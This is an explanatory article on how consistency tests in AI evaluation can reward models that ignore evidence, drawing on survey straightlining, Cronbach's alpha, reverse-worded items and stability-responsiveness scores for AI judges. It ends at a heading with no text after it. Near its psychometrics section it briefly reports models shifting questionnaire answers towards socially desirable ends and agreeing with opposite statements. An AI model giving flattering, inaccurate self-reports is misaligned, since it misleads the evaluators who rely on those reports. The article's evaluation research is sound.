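# When Consistent Answers Hide Inattention to Evidence in AI Evaluation

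## What consistency tests measure and why evaluators use them

A consistency test measures how often an AI model gives the same answer when an evaluator repeats a question, rewords it, reorders the answer options or disputes the reply. Evaluators mostly use these tests on language models, and often treat the results as evidence about a model's honesty, knowledge or values. But a model can also give consistent answers by ignoring the information that should determine them.

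In an invented exam question, a patient is short of breath and a CT scan shows a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The question asks for the diagnosis, and the options include pulmonary embolism (the name for such a clot) and pneumonia. A model answers "pulmonary embolism" and gives the same answer when an evaluator rewords the question four times, so it gets a perfect score for consistency. The evaluator then changes the scan result to show a patch of infected lung and no clot, but the model still answers "pulmonary embolism". It gives that diagnosis to anyone who is short of breath. The five wordings could not have exposed this habit, because the right answer was the same in all five.

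The scan result is the evidence in this question, meaning the part of the input that should decide the answer. A change to the input is relevant if it alters the correct answer, as reversing the scan result does, and irrelevant if it doesn't, as with rewording. Most consistency tests contain only irrelevant changes.

### The main kinds of test

There is no standard consistency test. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the research from 2019 to 2025 and found neither an agreed definition of consistency nor a public benchmark that covers all its aspects. Five test designs are common.

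| Test | What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Nothing: the model answers the identical input several times | Everything |
| Paraphrase | The wording | The meaning, and with it the facts and the right answer |
| Option order | The position of each answer on offer | The question and the content of the answers |
| Negation | The question becomes its opposite ("Is there a clot?", "Is there no clot?") | The facts, so a consistent model reverses its yes or no |
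| Challenge | A user disputes the first answer | The original question and its facts |

Repeated sampling measures only the randomness in a model's output, and a model whose output barely varies can still be badly wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to select genes that passed a statistical threshold. It found near-perfect agreement from run to run, yet some of the stable selections shared no genes with the reference list from a standard statistical package.

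Paraphrase tests depend on the quality of the paraphrases. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A language model and a separate classifier then checked that both versions asked for the same thing. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and confirmed 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

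A model that always picks the first option will pass every paraphrase test but fail when evaluators reorder the options. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that grade edited images, uses an order swap to check whether a model's preference depends on position, and repeated runs to check whether the preference stays the same when the model is asked again. Neither test would catch a model that picks "pulmonary embolism" wherever it appears in the list.

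In a challenge test, the evaluator scripts messages from a user who doubts the model's answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses four types of script: flat contradiction, confident assertion, repeated insistence and appeal to an authority. In each, the user states a false answer, as in "I am certain the answer is" followed by the falsehood. The model passes if it keeps its first answer.

### Testing without an answer key

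Evaluators have good reason to rely on these tests, because many of the questions they care about most have no answer key. People have no agreed list of correct moral judgements, can't look up what a model "really" believes, and can't mark the moves of a model that outplays every human at chess.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) present the strongest form of the argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Suppose that whenever some inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ stand in a relation *P*, their true answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ must stand in a relation *Q*. An evaluator can verify *P* without knowing any of the true answers. If the model's outputs violate *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts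 is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. The evaluator does not learn which one, but because the inference is deductive, a single violation proves there is an error, however far the model's ability exceeds the evaluator's.

Fluri and colleagues showed that the method works on a superhuman system, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win, so even a beginner can see that two different ratings cannot both be right. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

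Fluri and colleagues used the same approach to find contradictions in language models. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation check on 10.9% of forecasting questions and the paraphrase check on 12.5%. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This last check does change the evidence, but a model fails only if its decision moves in the wrong direction, so a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

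Checks of this kind are also easy to produce in large numbers. Software engineers have used them since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing, in which a tester specifies how outputs should change, or stay the same, when inputs change. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that one such rule can generate millions of test cases without human labels. His group's study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), ran 561,267 tests on three models and found an average failure rate of 18%. But when the researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In many of the others, the edit had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. A contradiction therefore proves an error only if the two questions are equivalent, which has to be checked when they are written in ordinary language.

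Consistency tests detect faults that an overall accuracy score misses, even when an answer key exists. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that paraphrasing the questions typically changed overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, with gains on some questions cancelling losses on others.

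Some evidence also suggests that consistency predicts accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten logical checks to models' forecasts and compared the violations with how the forecasts later turned out. On questions from prediction markets, the most informative check tested whether the probability a model gave to *A*, times the probability it gave to *B* given *A*, equaled the probability it gave to both. Violations of that rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92. This is a high correlation for a score that an evaluator can compute before any of the events has happened, although part of it arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

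The other checks varied a great deal, and one reason may be that some can be passed without considering the question. As Paleka and colleagues note, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional-probability check, which requires an answer of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, where the model answers 0.5. By the same reasoning, it passes seven of the ten checks and fails three. On a second set of questions, drawn from news articles, the three checks it fails correlated with forecasting error at 0.63 to 0.75 on the study's betting-based measure, while the seven it passes ranged from −0.36 to 0.54. The pattern is looser on the market questions, so it only hints at this explanation.

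Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could also help detect lies, on the assumption that a truthful speaker can stay consistent more easily than a liar. Police interviewers and barristers work on the same assumption. It makes a contradiction a reason to suspect a model, but consistency is a much weaker reason to trust one, because a short, rigid story is easy to keep straight even when it is false.

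All of these arguments rely on failed checks. A failed check shows that something is wrong, but a pass may mean only that the evaluator tested the wrong thing, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) makes this point precise for models that read charts. If a model makes the same error whatever the colours and fonts, comparing its answers across restyled charts will not reveal the error. The paper instead proposes editing the data behind the chart, keeping the style, and checking that the answer changes by the amount the edit implies.

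### Reliability, validity and constructs

Psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological and educational traits, has long distinguished reliability, which passing a consistency test establishes, from validity, which it does not. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when it should, usually expressed as a coefficient between 0 and 1. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of a particular thing. A bathroom scale jammed at 70 kg gives the same reading no matter who stands on it, so its readings are repeatable but are not valid measurements of weight.

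A construct is the property that a test is designed to measure. Honesty, moral sensitivity and mathematical ability are all constructs, which evaluators cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care about whether a system can do mathematics and not much about its score on a given mathematics benchmark. The score matters only as evidence of that ability.

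Validity therefore depends on how a test's scores are interpreted and is not a property of the test itself, a view that Shepard (2016) describes as the consensus after a century of argument. Paraphrase results that are good evidence that a model's answers do not depend on wording can still be poor evidence that it knows medicine. Benchmark designers often give no evidence for their interpretation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

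### Consistent, correct and attentive to the evidence

A model is consistent if its answer stays the same when the input changes in irrelevant ways. It is correct if its answer is true, and it uses the evidence if its answer depends on the part of the input that should determine it. A model can have one of these properties without the others, though people are tempted to infer the other two from a high consistency score.

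In the lung example, one model might use every scan but have learned the wrong drug for clots. It will name that drug under all five wordings and switch to another when the scan shows pneumonia instead. Another model ignores the scans and diagnoses a clot in every breathless patient. If 70 of the 100 patients in the test have one, it gets 70% accuracy and perfect consistency. Because a constant output looks perfectly stable when tested only with edits that shouldn't change it, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests two groups of edits separately: paraphrases and irrelevant additions, which should leave the model's estimates alone, and omissions and contradictions, which should move them.

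A clinical study shows how much consistency and correctness can differ. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five models, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer, 200 questions from each of three medical question sets. Each question came in five styles: the original wording, a formal version, a simplified version, one that told the model to act as a physician, and a bare version. The models generated answers without randomness, so any change in an answer came from the change in style.

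The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent of the five models and the least accurate, apart from a model not trained to follow instructions. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of 200 questions (63.5%). On 77 of those, the answer was wrong. At most 50 of the 127 unanimous answers were therefore right, about 39%, compared with 40% accuracy over the whole set. For this model on this exam, an answer that stayed the same across all five wordings was no more likely to be right than its answers overall.

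One of the 77 concerns a 38-year-old woman who has chest pain while sitting at her desk and at night, when it wakes her. The pattern points to a spasm of the heart's arteries, which nitrates relieve. Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, in all five styles. It may have used the timing of the pain but gotten the treatment wrong, or it may choose a beta-blocker whenever a question mentions chest pain, regardless of the other details. Hariprasad didn't change any symptoms or test results, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

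The same limit applies to PubMedQA, which pairs each question with a research abstract and offers the answers yes, no and maybe. Gemma 2 scored 33%, no better than guessing among three options, with a consistency score of 0.845. The model may have ignored the abstracts or misunderstood them, and evaluators could distinguish these explanations only by changing the abstracts.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Consistency and accuracy correlated at −0.51 among models of up to 15 billion parameters, where more consistent models tended to be less accurate, and at +0.79 among larger models. Plotted together, the results form a U, with very consistent models at both ends of the accuracy scale. A consistency score alone therefore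 does not show whether a model's accuracy is high or low.

The scores of the six weakest models suggest what the left arm consists of. These models come from five different families, yet their scores are nearly identical on every benchmark: 22% on one, 27% on another and 23% on a third. Independent guessing would put them all near 25%. Always choosing the same option number would produce this agreement, because each benchmark has a fixed share of right answers in each position. Lunardi and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and a quirk in the scoring could have had the same effect. But they kept the answer options in their original order throughout, so a model that always chose the same option number would have earned a perfect consistency score.

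On the right arm, consistency goes with correctness, which makes it a useful sign for a capable model, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. Lunardi and colleagues found weak evidence that the training data for some models included the older benchmarks. A model that has memorized a correct answer can give it under any paraphrase, and might still give it after the facts in the question are changed. Every paraphrase in the study kept the facts unchanged.

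## Survey respondents who answer without reading

Survey researchers dealt with respondents who ignore the questions long before anyone tested a language model. A teenager who has to rate 64 statements about social media during a school lesson can tick "somewhat agree" for all of them. Researchers call this straightlining, and one common explanation is that people do it to save effort when a questionnaire is long or dull. These answers don't depend on what the statements say, but they are very consistent, which can raise a questionnaire's score on the most common measure of reliability.

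### How constant answers raise Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting. It depends on whether people who score high on one item (a question or statement) also score high on the others. For a questionnaire with *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how much people's scores differ from one another. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the same people score high on every item, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

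Suppose that each person ticks one answer throughout, and that different people favor different answers. Every item then has the same variance, *v*, because every column of the data contains the same numbers. The item variances add up to *kv*. Each person's total is *k* times their favorite answer, and multiplying a set of numbers by *k* multiplies its variance by *k*², so the variance of the total is *k*²*v*. Alpha is therefore

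*k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *kv*/*k*²*v*) = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/*k*) = 1

Three people who tick nothing but 1s, nothing but 3s and nothing but 5s produce a perfectly reliable questionnaire, whatever it asks.

Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, measured straightlining in a survey of 3,285 high-school students in Bergen, Norway. For each student, they found the longest run of identical answers across 64 consecutive statements, which covered many topics but shared a five-point scale. The median longest run was 7. They used a standard rule for statistical outliers to set a cut-off of 16, and classified the 177 students (5.4%) with runs of at least that length as straightliners.

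They then calculated alpha separately for the straightliners and for everyone else. On five items about negative acts and exclusion, alpha was 0.99 among the straightliners and 0.79 among the other 3,108 students. On three items about sources of concern, it was 0.90 among the straightliners and 0.64 among the others. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum, so on the second scale only the straightliners' answers would have passed. Removing all 177 straightliners changed alpha for the whole sample by at most 0.05, because there were so few of them. In an evaluation of a single AI model, the same model supplies every answer, so if it is inattentive, there are no other respondents to limit the effect.

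Some straightlining is sincere. A student who has never been bullied online should answer "never" to every question about online bullying. Skogen and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 40% of participants straightlined but only about 2% did so implausibly. They acknowledge that their own 177 straightliners may include honest respondents.

Other kinds of carelessness usually lower alpha. Someone who ticks boxes at random gives unrelated answers, which weakens the correlations between items. But Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, found an exception in health questionnaires from about 33,000 Hong Kong adolescents. On each of two items about physical functioning, about 80% of the students gave the top answer. Anyone ticking at random would tend to score lower on both, so a few such people would strengthen the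 correlation between the two items and raise alpha.

### Reliability as a ceiling on validity

Classical test theory explains why a reliable score can still be worthless. It treats a person's score as the sum of a true score and random error. The true score is the average the person would get over many independent repetitions of the test. Despite its name, it need not be related to the trait the test is meant to measure. A straightliner, who always picks the same answer, has a true score equal to that answer's value times the number of items.

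Reliability is the squared correlation between *X* and *T*. Now take an outside criterion, *Y*, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Random error is unrelated to the diagnosis, so *X* can correlate with *Y* only through *T*:

corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*X*, *T*) × corr(*T*, *Y*)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between a test and any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A reliability of 0.81 allows a correlation of up to 0.9, but the correlation could still be zero, because the true score may be unrelated to the criterion. The bound is useful mainly for ruling tests out. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with any criterion cannot exceed about 0.63.

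Real questionnaires can correlate with an outside measure far less than their reliability allows. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, report on a 20-item depression questionnaire that 242 patients completed. Its alpha of 0.93 would allow a correlation of 0.96, but its correlation with a diagnosis from a structured interview was 0.40. Part of the gap exists because a graded score cannot correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no diagnosis, but most of it has some other cause.

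Making a test more reliable can make it less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. In a passage quoted in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993), she writes that "Reliability is paradoxical." She calls a property of a test paradoxical if validity "is not a monotonic function of that property", meaning that validity does not keep rising as the property increases.

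Engelhard credits the clearest explanation of the attenuation paradox to a 1946 paper by Ledyard Tucker. If an arithmetic test had ten equally difficult and perfectly reliable problems, anyone who could solve one could solve them all. The only possible scores would be 0 and 10, so the test could not distinguish an excellent student from one who was barely good enough. With less reliable problems, stronger students would succeed more often than weaker ones, and the total scores would rank students roughly by ability. Past a certain point, extra reliability therefore lowers validity even as it raises the maximum possible validity. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, objected that an ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong measure here because the relationship is curved. He found that with a suitable coefficient, the paradox occurs over a smaller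 range but does not disappear.

Test designers face a related trade-off when they choose items. Smits and colleagues show that, other things being equal, stronger correlations between items raise alpha but weaken the total score's correlation with an outside criterion. For example, if five items with equal variances each correlate at 0.3 with the criterion and at 0.2 with one another, alpha is 0.56 and the total correlates with the criterion at 0.50. If the items instead correlate with one another at 0.8, alpha rises to 0.95 but the total's correlation with the criterion falls to 0.33, because each item mostly repeats what the others measure. When Smits and colleagues chose the best five of ten depression items, once for alpha and once for predicting the diagnosis, the two selections shared only one item. An AI evaluation made up of many paraphrases of one question is an extreme case of this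 repetition between items.

### Respondents who never vary

Most consistency scores in AI evaluations measure raw agreement, the share of answers that match when the evaluator repeats the question. Alpha, like a correlation between two sittings, depends on differences between respondents, so it can give a very different result for the same behavior.

A model that answers "agree" to everything has a raw agreement of 100%. But if it is the only respondent, or if every other model also answers "agree" to everything, all the variances in the formula for alpha are zero and alpha is undefined. Add a little random noise to the answers and alpha will be close to zero, while raw agreement barely drops. And in a group of models that each repeat a different answer, alpha is 1. A reported coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the respondents were and how much they differed. (Chance-corrected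 agreement, a common statistic for AI judges, raises a similar difficulty.)

When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire, most answers did not vary, even at settings that add randomness. The usual statistical checks require variation, so the researchers created it by asking the models to play 100 different characters. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, ran 17 models ten times each and, before fitting its statistical model, had to drop the items on which no answer varied. Statistics from the remaining items cannot show whether every model sincerely rejected the dropped statements or whether the models shared a habit of rejecting such statements unread.

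### Remedies and their weaknesses

The oldest remedy is to mix in reverse-worded items. Reversing a statement is a relevant change, because anyone who reads both versions has to answer them differently. A questionnaire on extraversion, for example, might include both "I make friends easily" and "I prefer to be alone", so that an attentive respondent has to agree with one and disagree with the other. Before adding up the answers, the scorer flips those to the reversed items. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of *a* becomes 5 − *a*. With five items in each direction, a straightliner's total is 5*a* + 5(5 − *a*) = 25, the midpoint, whichever answer they choose. Straightliners can no longer raise alpha, and usually lower it. In Fong and colleagues' data, a mental-health scale with one item in each direction had an alpha of 0.33, which they estimated could be as high as 0.66 without careless answers.

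Even people who are paying attention can answer reverse-worded items incorrectly. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, explain that an introvert has to think harder about "I am not extroverted" than about "I am introverted", and is more likely to get it wrong. Others read every statement but tend to agree with whatever they read, which is called acquiescence. These causes can produce identical patterns of answers, so researchers often cannot tell from the data which one was responsible. As few as 10% careless respondents can make a questionnaire about one trait look as if it measures two. Nieto and colleagues also tested a popular statistical correction that estimates each person's general tendency to agree. The corrected model fit the data better, but it estimated people's true scores no more accurately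 than a model without the correction.

Attention checks test for carelessness directly. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) describes bogus items, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", and instructed-response items, such as "Please click strongly agree". These items can irritate respondents. Someone who clicks "strongly agree" throughout will also pass the instructed-response item. Skogen and colleagues point out that excluding the people who fail can make a sample less representative if attentive people differ from inattentive ones on the subject of the survey.

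Long-string counts, the method used in the Norwegian study, require no extra questions, but the cut-off is arbitrary. They also miss anyone who ticks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and starts again, and they work best on long sets of items about different things. Schroeders and colleagues compared several such indices with a machine-learning detector that also used response times, in an online study where they had told some participants to answer inattentively. The detector had outperformed the older indices on simulated data, but not on real people's answers, which were much more erratic. The researchers judged the precision of every method unsatisfactory.

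Researchers can also compare questionnaire scores with other measures. Convergent evidence shows that a score correlates with other measures of the same or a related trait, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not correlate too strongly with measures of different traits. Convergent evidence is weak when the same answering habit affects both measures. In the Norwegian data, the scores for different aspects of social media use were more strongly correlated among straightliners than among other students. Among girls, the standardized association between sources of concern and anxiety was 0.48 for the 54 straightliners and 0.21 for the rest, possibly because some of the straightliners also answered the anxiety questionnaire without reading it.

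Discriminant evidence could expose such a habit, because the habit would also make scores correlate on traits that should be unrelated. But using this evidence requires a theory of which traits should be unrelated. Psychologists have decades of data on people to draw on, whereas Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has established that the same traits exist in language models, let alone how they relate.

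### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether psychological questionnaires are reliable and valid when given to language models. They gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists have validated on people: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each model saw each item separately and completed every questionnaire five times.

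Jung and colleagues measured reliability by counting how many answers stayed the same after three irrelevant changes. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 people who had answered both versions. Most models also kept at least 75% of their answers when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism inventory. The researchers rate reliability as moderate overall.

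The convergent evidence looked good, because three correlations matched what studies of people had led the researchers to expect. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, however, none of these correlations would reach the usual 5% significance threshold on a two-sided test.

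The researchers then compared the questionnaire scores with how the models behaved in ordinary tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got the better-off areas. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. In all three cases, the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behavior. On the racism measure, larger models within a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show more bias in their recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women were full of phrases about warmth and generosity.

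These comparisons use a single task for each construct and only 16 models, because one other model could not follow the task instructions. Word counts are also a debatable measure of sexism. The study is therefore better evidence that the questionnaires fail to predict these behaviors than that they predict the opposite. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That would also explain the convergent correlations, since a model trained to reject offensive statements would score low on both sexism and racism.

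### Models that agree with opposite statements

Reverse-worded items show whether a model's answers depend on a statement's meaning. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire on a five-point scale and found that the models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. They then flipped the answers to the reversed items and compared the averages for the two kinds of item. The difference should be near zero for an attentive respondent and would be 4 for one who strongly agreed with everything. It averaged close to zero among about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

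When the same models played 100 characters on a second questionnaire, alpha looked good, reaching 0.94 for Llama 2. But the answers did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Sühr and colleagues concluded that alpha should not count as evidence of reliability when this happens.

The arithmetic of this check is easy to get wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects an earlier version that subtracted the average for reversed items from the average for ordinary ones without flipping the scores of either. That index is zero for a respondent who agrees with everything and large for one who reads carefully, the reverse of what a measure of acquiescence should do. The earlier version also compared human answers that were already flipped on 13 items with model answers that were not. After the corrections,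 GPT-5.4-mini fell from first place among 37 models to tenth among 36.

Some models lean towards "no" rather than "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found this lean on English questions, the opposite of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

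The largest study of the problem is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models 29 instruments covering personality and attitudes to risk. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to ordinary items, *R* the average answer to reversed items (not flipped) and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

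trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. A person who averages 4.5 on ordinary items and 1.5 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4.5 and no bias.

Among nearly 21,000 people, those who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across five personality traits. Models that agreed more with a statement also agreed more with its opposite, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate from these correlations that response bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 personality items.

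Alpha depended almost entirely on the design of the instrument. It ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but turned negative on balanced instruments, falling to −0.52 on one task. Tests that use choices instead of statements had the same problem. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B regardless of what it offers will look like a risk-taker.

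The share of variation describes differences between models, so if developers had trained all 56 to have much the same personality, even a small bias would account for most of the variation that remained. But the models also scored near the midpoint on every trait, so their average answers to ordinary and reversed items were not far apart. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, which Meyer and colleagues tested in April and May 2026, than in the open ones, but it was still well above the average person's.

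Balanced items detect only answering habits that don't depend on an item's content. A model that reads each statement and picks the more flattering answer will agree that it is kind, deny that it is cruel, and show no bias on this measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models shifted their answers towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they saw more of a questionnaire. The shift was larger in more capable models.

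## Measuring stability and responsiveness together

Evaluators can extend the idea behind reverse-worded items to any test of an AI model by pairing irrelevant changes, such as rewordings, with relevant ones and scoring each kind separately. Stability (S) is the share of irrelevant changes after which the model's answer stays the same. Responsiveness (R) is the share of relevant changes after which its answer changes. A model that diagnoses a clot in every breathless patient has an S of 1 and an R of 0.

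### Defining the two scores

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define both scores for AI judges, which are language models that grade or classify the output of other models. Suppose a judge gives the verdict *J*(*x*) on an item *x*, and an edit *T* turns the item into *Tx*. As before, the edit is relevant if it changes the correct verdict. Then

S = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)] for irrelevant edits

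R = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)] for relevant edits

Both probabilities depend on the items and edits in the test, so the same model can get different scores with a different set of edits. S and R also don't measure whether the verdicts are correct. A model that always gave the opposite of the correct yes-or-no answer about a scan would have perfect S and R, so evaluators need to check accuracy as well.

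The idea of measuring stability and responsiveness together comes from CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the output in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both tests on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. When they changed the same name in both questions, a model built on BERT, an early language model, switched its answer on 11.8% of pairs. When they changed the name in only one question, so that the two could no longer be duplicates, the model still called 35.1% of the pairs duplicates.

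A model that never changes its answer can still pass some directional tests, including Fluri and colleagues' bail check. Ribeiro and colleagues added insults such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and required only that the sentiment score not rise by more than 0.1, so a model whose score stayed the same would pass.

Whether an edit is relevant depends on the construct being measured. Making a text more formal is irrelevant if the judge is grading how well the evidence supports a claim, but relevant if it is grading tone. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline doesn't affect how happy the customer is, but replacing England with Turkey in one of two equivalent questions about England's population gives them different meanings. The size of an edit doesn't determine its relevance. As Chen and colleagues point out, changing "some" to "all" can make a claim go beyond its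 evidence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the claim unchanged.

### Four ways to answer 100 questions

Imagine a test with 100 patient records, each including a scan result and followed by the question "Does this patient have a clot in the lung?" Half of the scans show a clot. The evaluator writes two more versions of each record, one that rewords the same facts and one that reverses the scan result. Comparing the original answers with those on the reworded versions gives S, and comparing them with those on the reversed versions gives R.

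| How the model answers | S | R | S + R − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always contradicts its answer to the original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reads each version and is right 95% of the time | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.81 |

The coin-flipper's and careful reader's scores are averages over many tests, and the careful reader's are correct only if its mistakes on different versions are independent. The careful reader's answers follow the expected pattern when it is right on both versions or wrong on both, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

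The first three models ignore the scan, and for all of them S and R add up to 1. The reason is simple. Suppose a model picks each answer at random, with fixed probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that don't depend on the input, and picks independently each time. The chance that two of its answers match is the sum of the squared probabilities, whichever versions it is answering. Therefore

S = *q*₁² + … + *q*ₖ²

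R = 1 − (*q*₁² + … + *q*ₖ²)

and S + R = 1. A model that says yes 70% of the time regardless of the scan has an S of 0.58 and an R of 0.42. The model that always contradicts itself doesn't pick independently, but a similar argument covers it. If a model changes its answer with the same probability *f* after both kinds of edit, then S = 1 − *f* and R = *f*.

S + R − 1 is the rate at which a model changes its answer after relevant edits minus the rate after irrelevant ones. Medical statisticians call the same formula Youden's index and use it to score diagnostic tests. The score averages zero for any policy that ignores the input and draws each answer independently, but it can differ from zero by chance in a small test. With 100 records, the coin-flipper would score between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of tests.

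A model can also score above zero without using the evidence if the relevant edits differ from the irrelevant ones in some other way. For example, if reversing the scan result changed more words than rewording did, a model that switched its answer whenever many words changed would look responsive.

### Whether one number is enough

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. Their proof covers any score that treats S and R alike and never falls when either rises. Such a score is the same for a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does, so if one passes, the other does too. If the score is instead a weighted average, with weight λ on S and 1 − λ on R, these two judges score λ and 1 − λ, and any pass mark below the larger of those numbers lets at least one of them pass.

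This is true, but it only rules out low pass marks. A single number can still separate a good judge from a degenerate one if the pass mark is high enough. On a plain average of S and R, the two extreme judges and the coin-flipper all score 0.5, so a pass mark of 0.75 excludes all three. A pass mark on S + R − 1 also works if it is far enough above zero to allow for chance. The harmonic mean, 2SR/(S + R), gives the two extreme judges 0 but the coin-flipper 0.5, so its pass mark also has to be above 0.5.

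The combined score S + R − 1 can't show what a mediocre judge is doing wrong. A judge with stability S = 0.95 and responsiveness R = 0.55 scores 0.5, and so does a judge with S = 0.55 and R = 0.95. The first misses 45% of the changes that matter, while the second changes its verdict after 45% of the changes that don't. Ranking them requires deciding which mistake is worse, and reporting S and R separately leaves that decision to the reader.

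### Whether stability limits responsiveness

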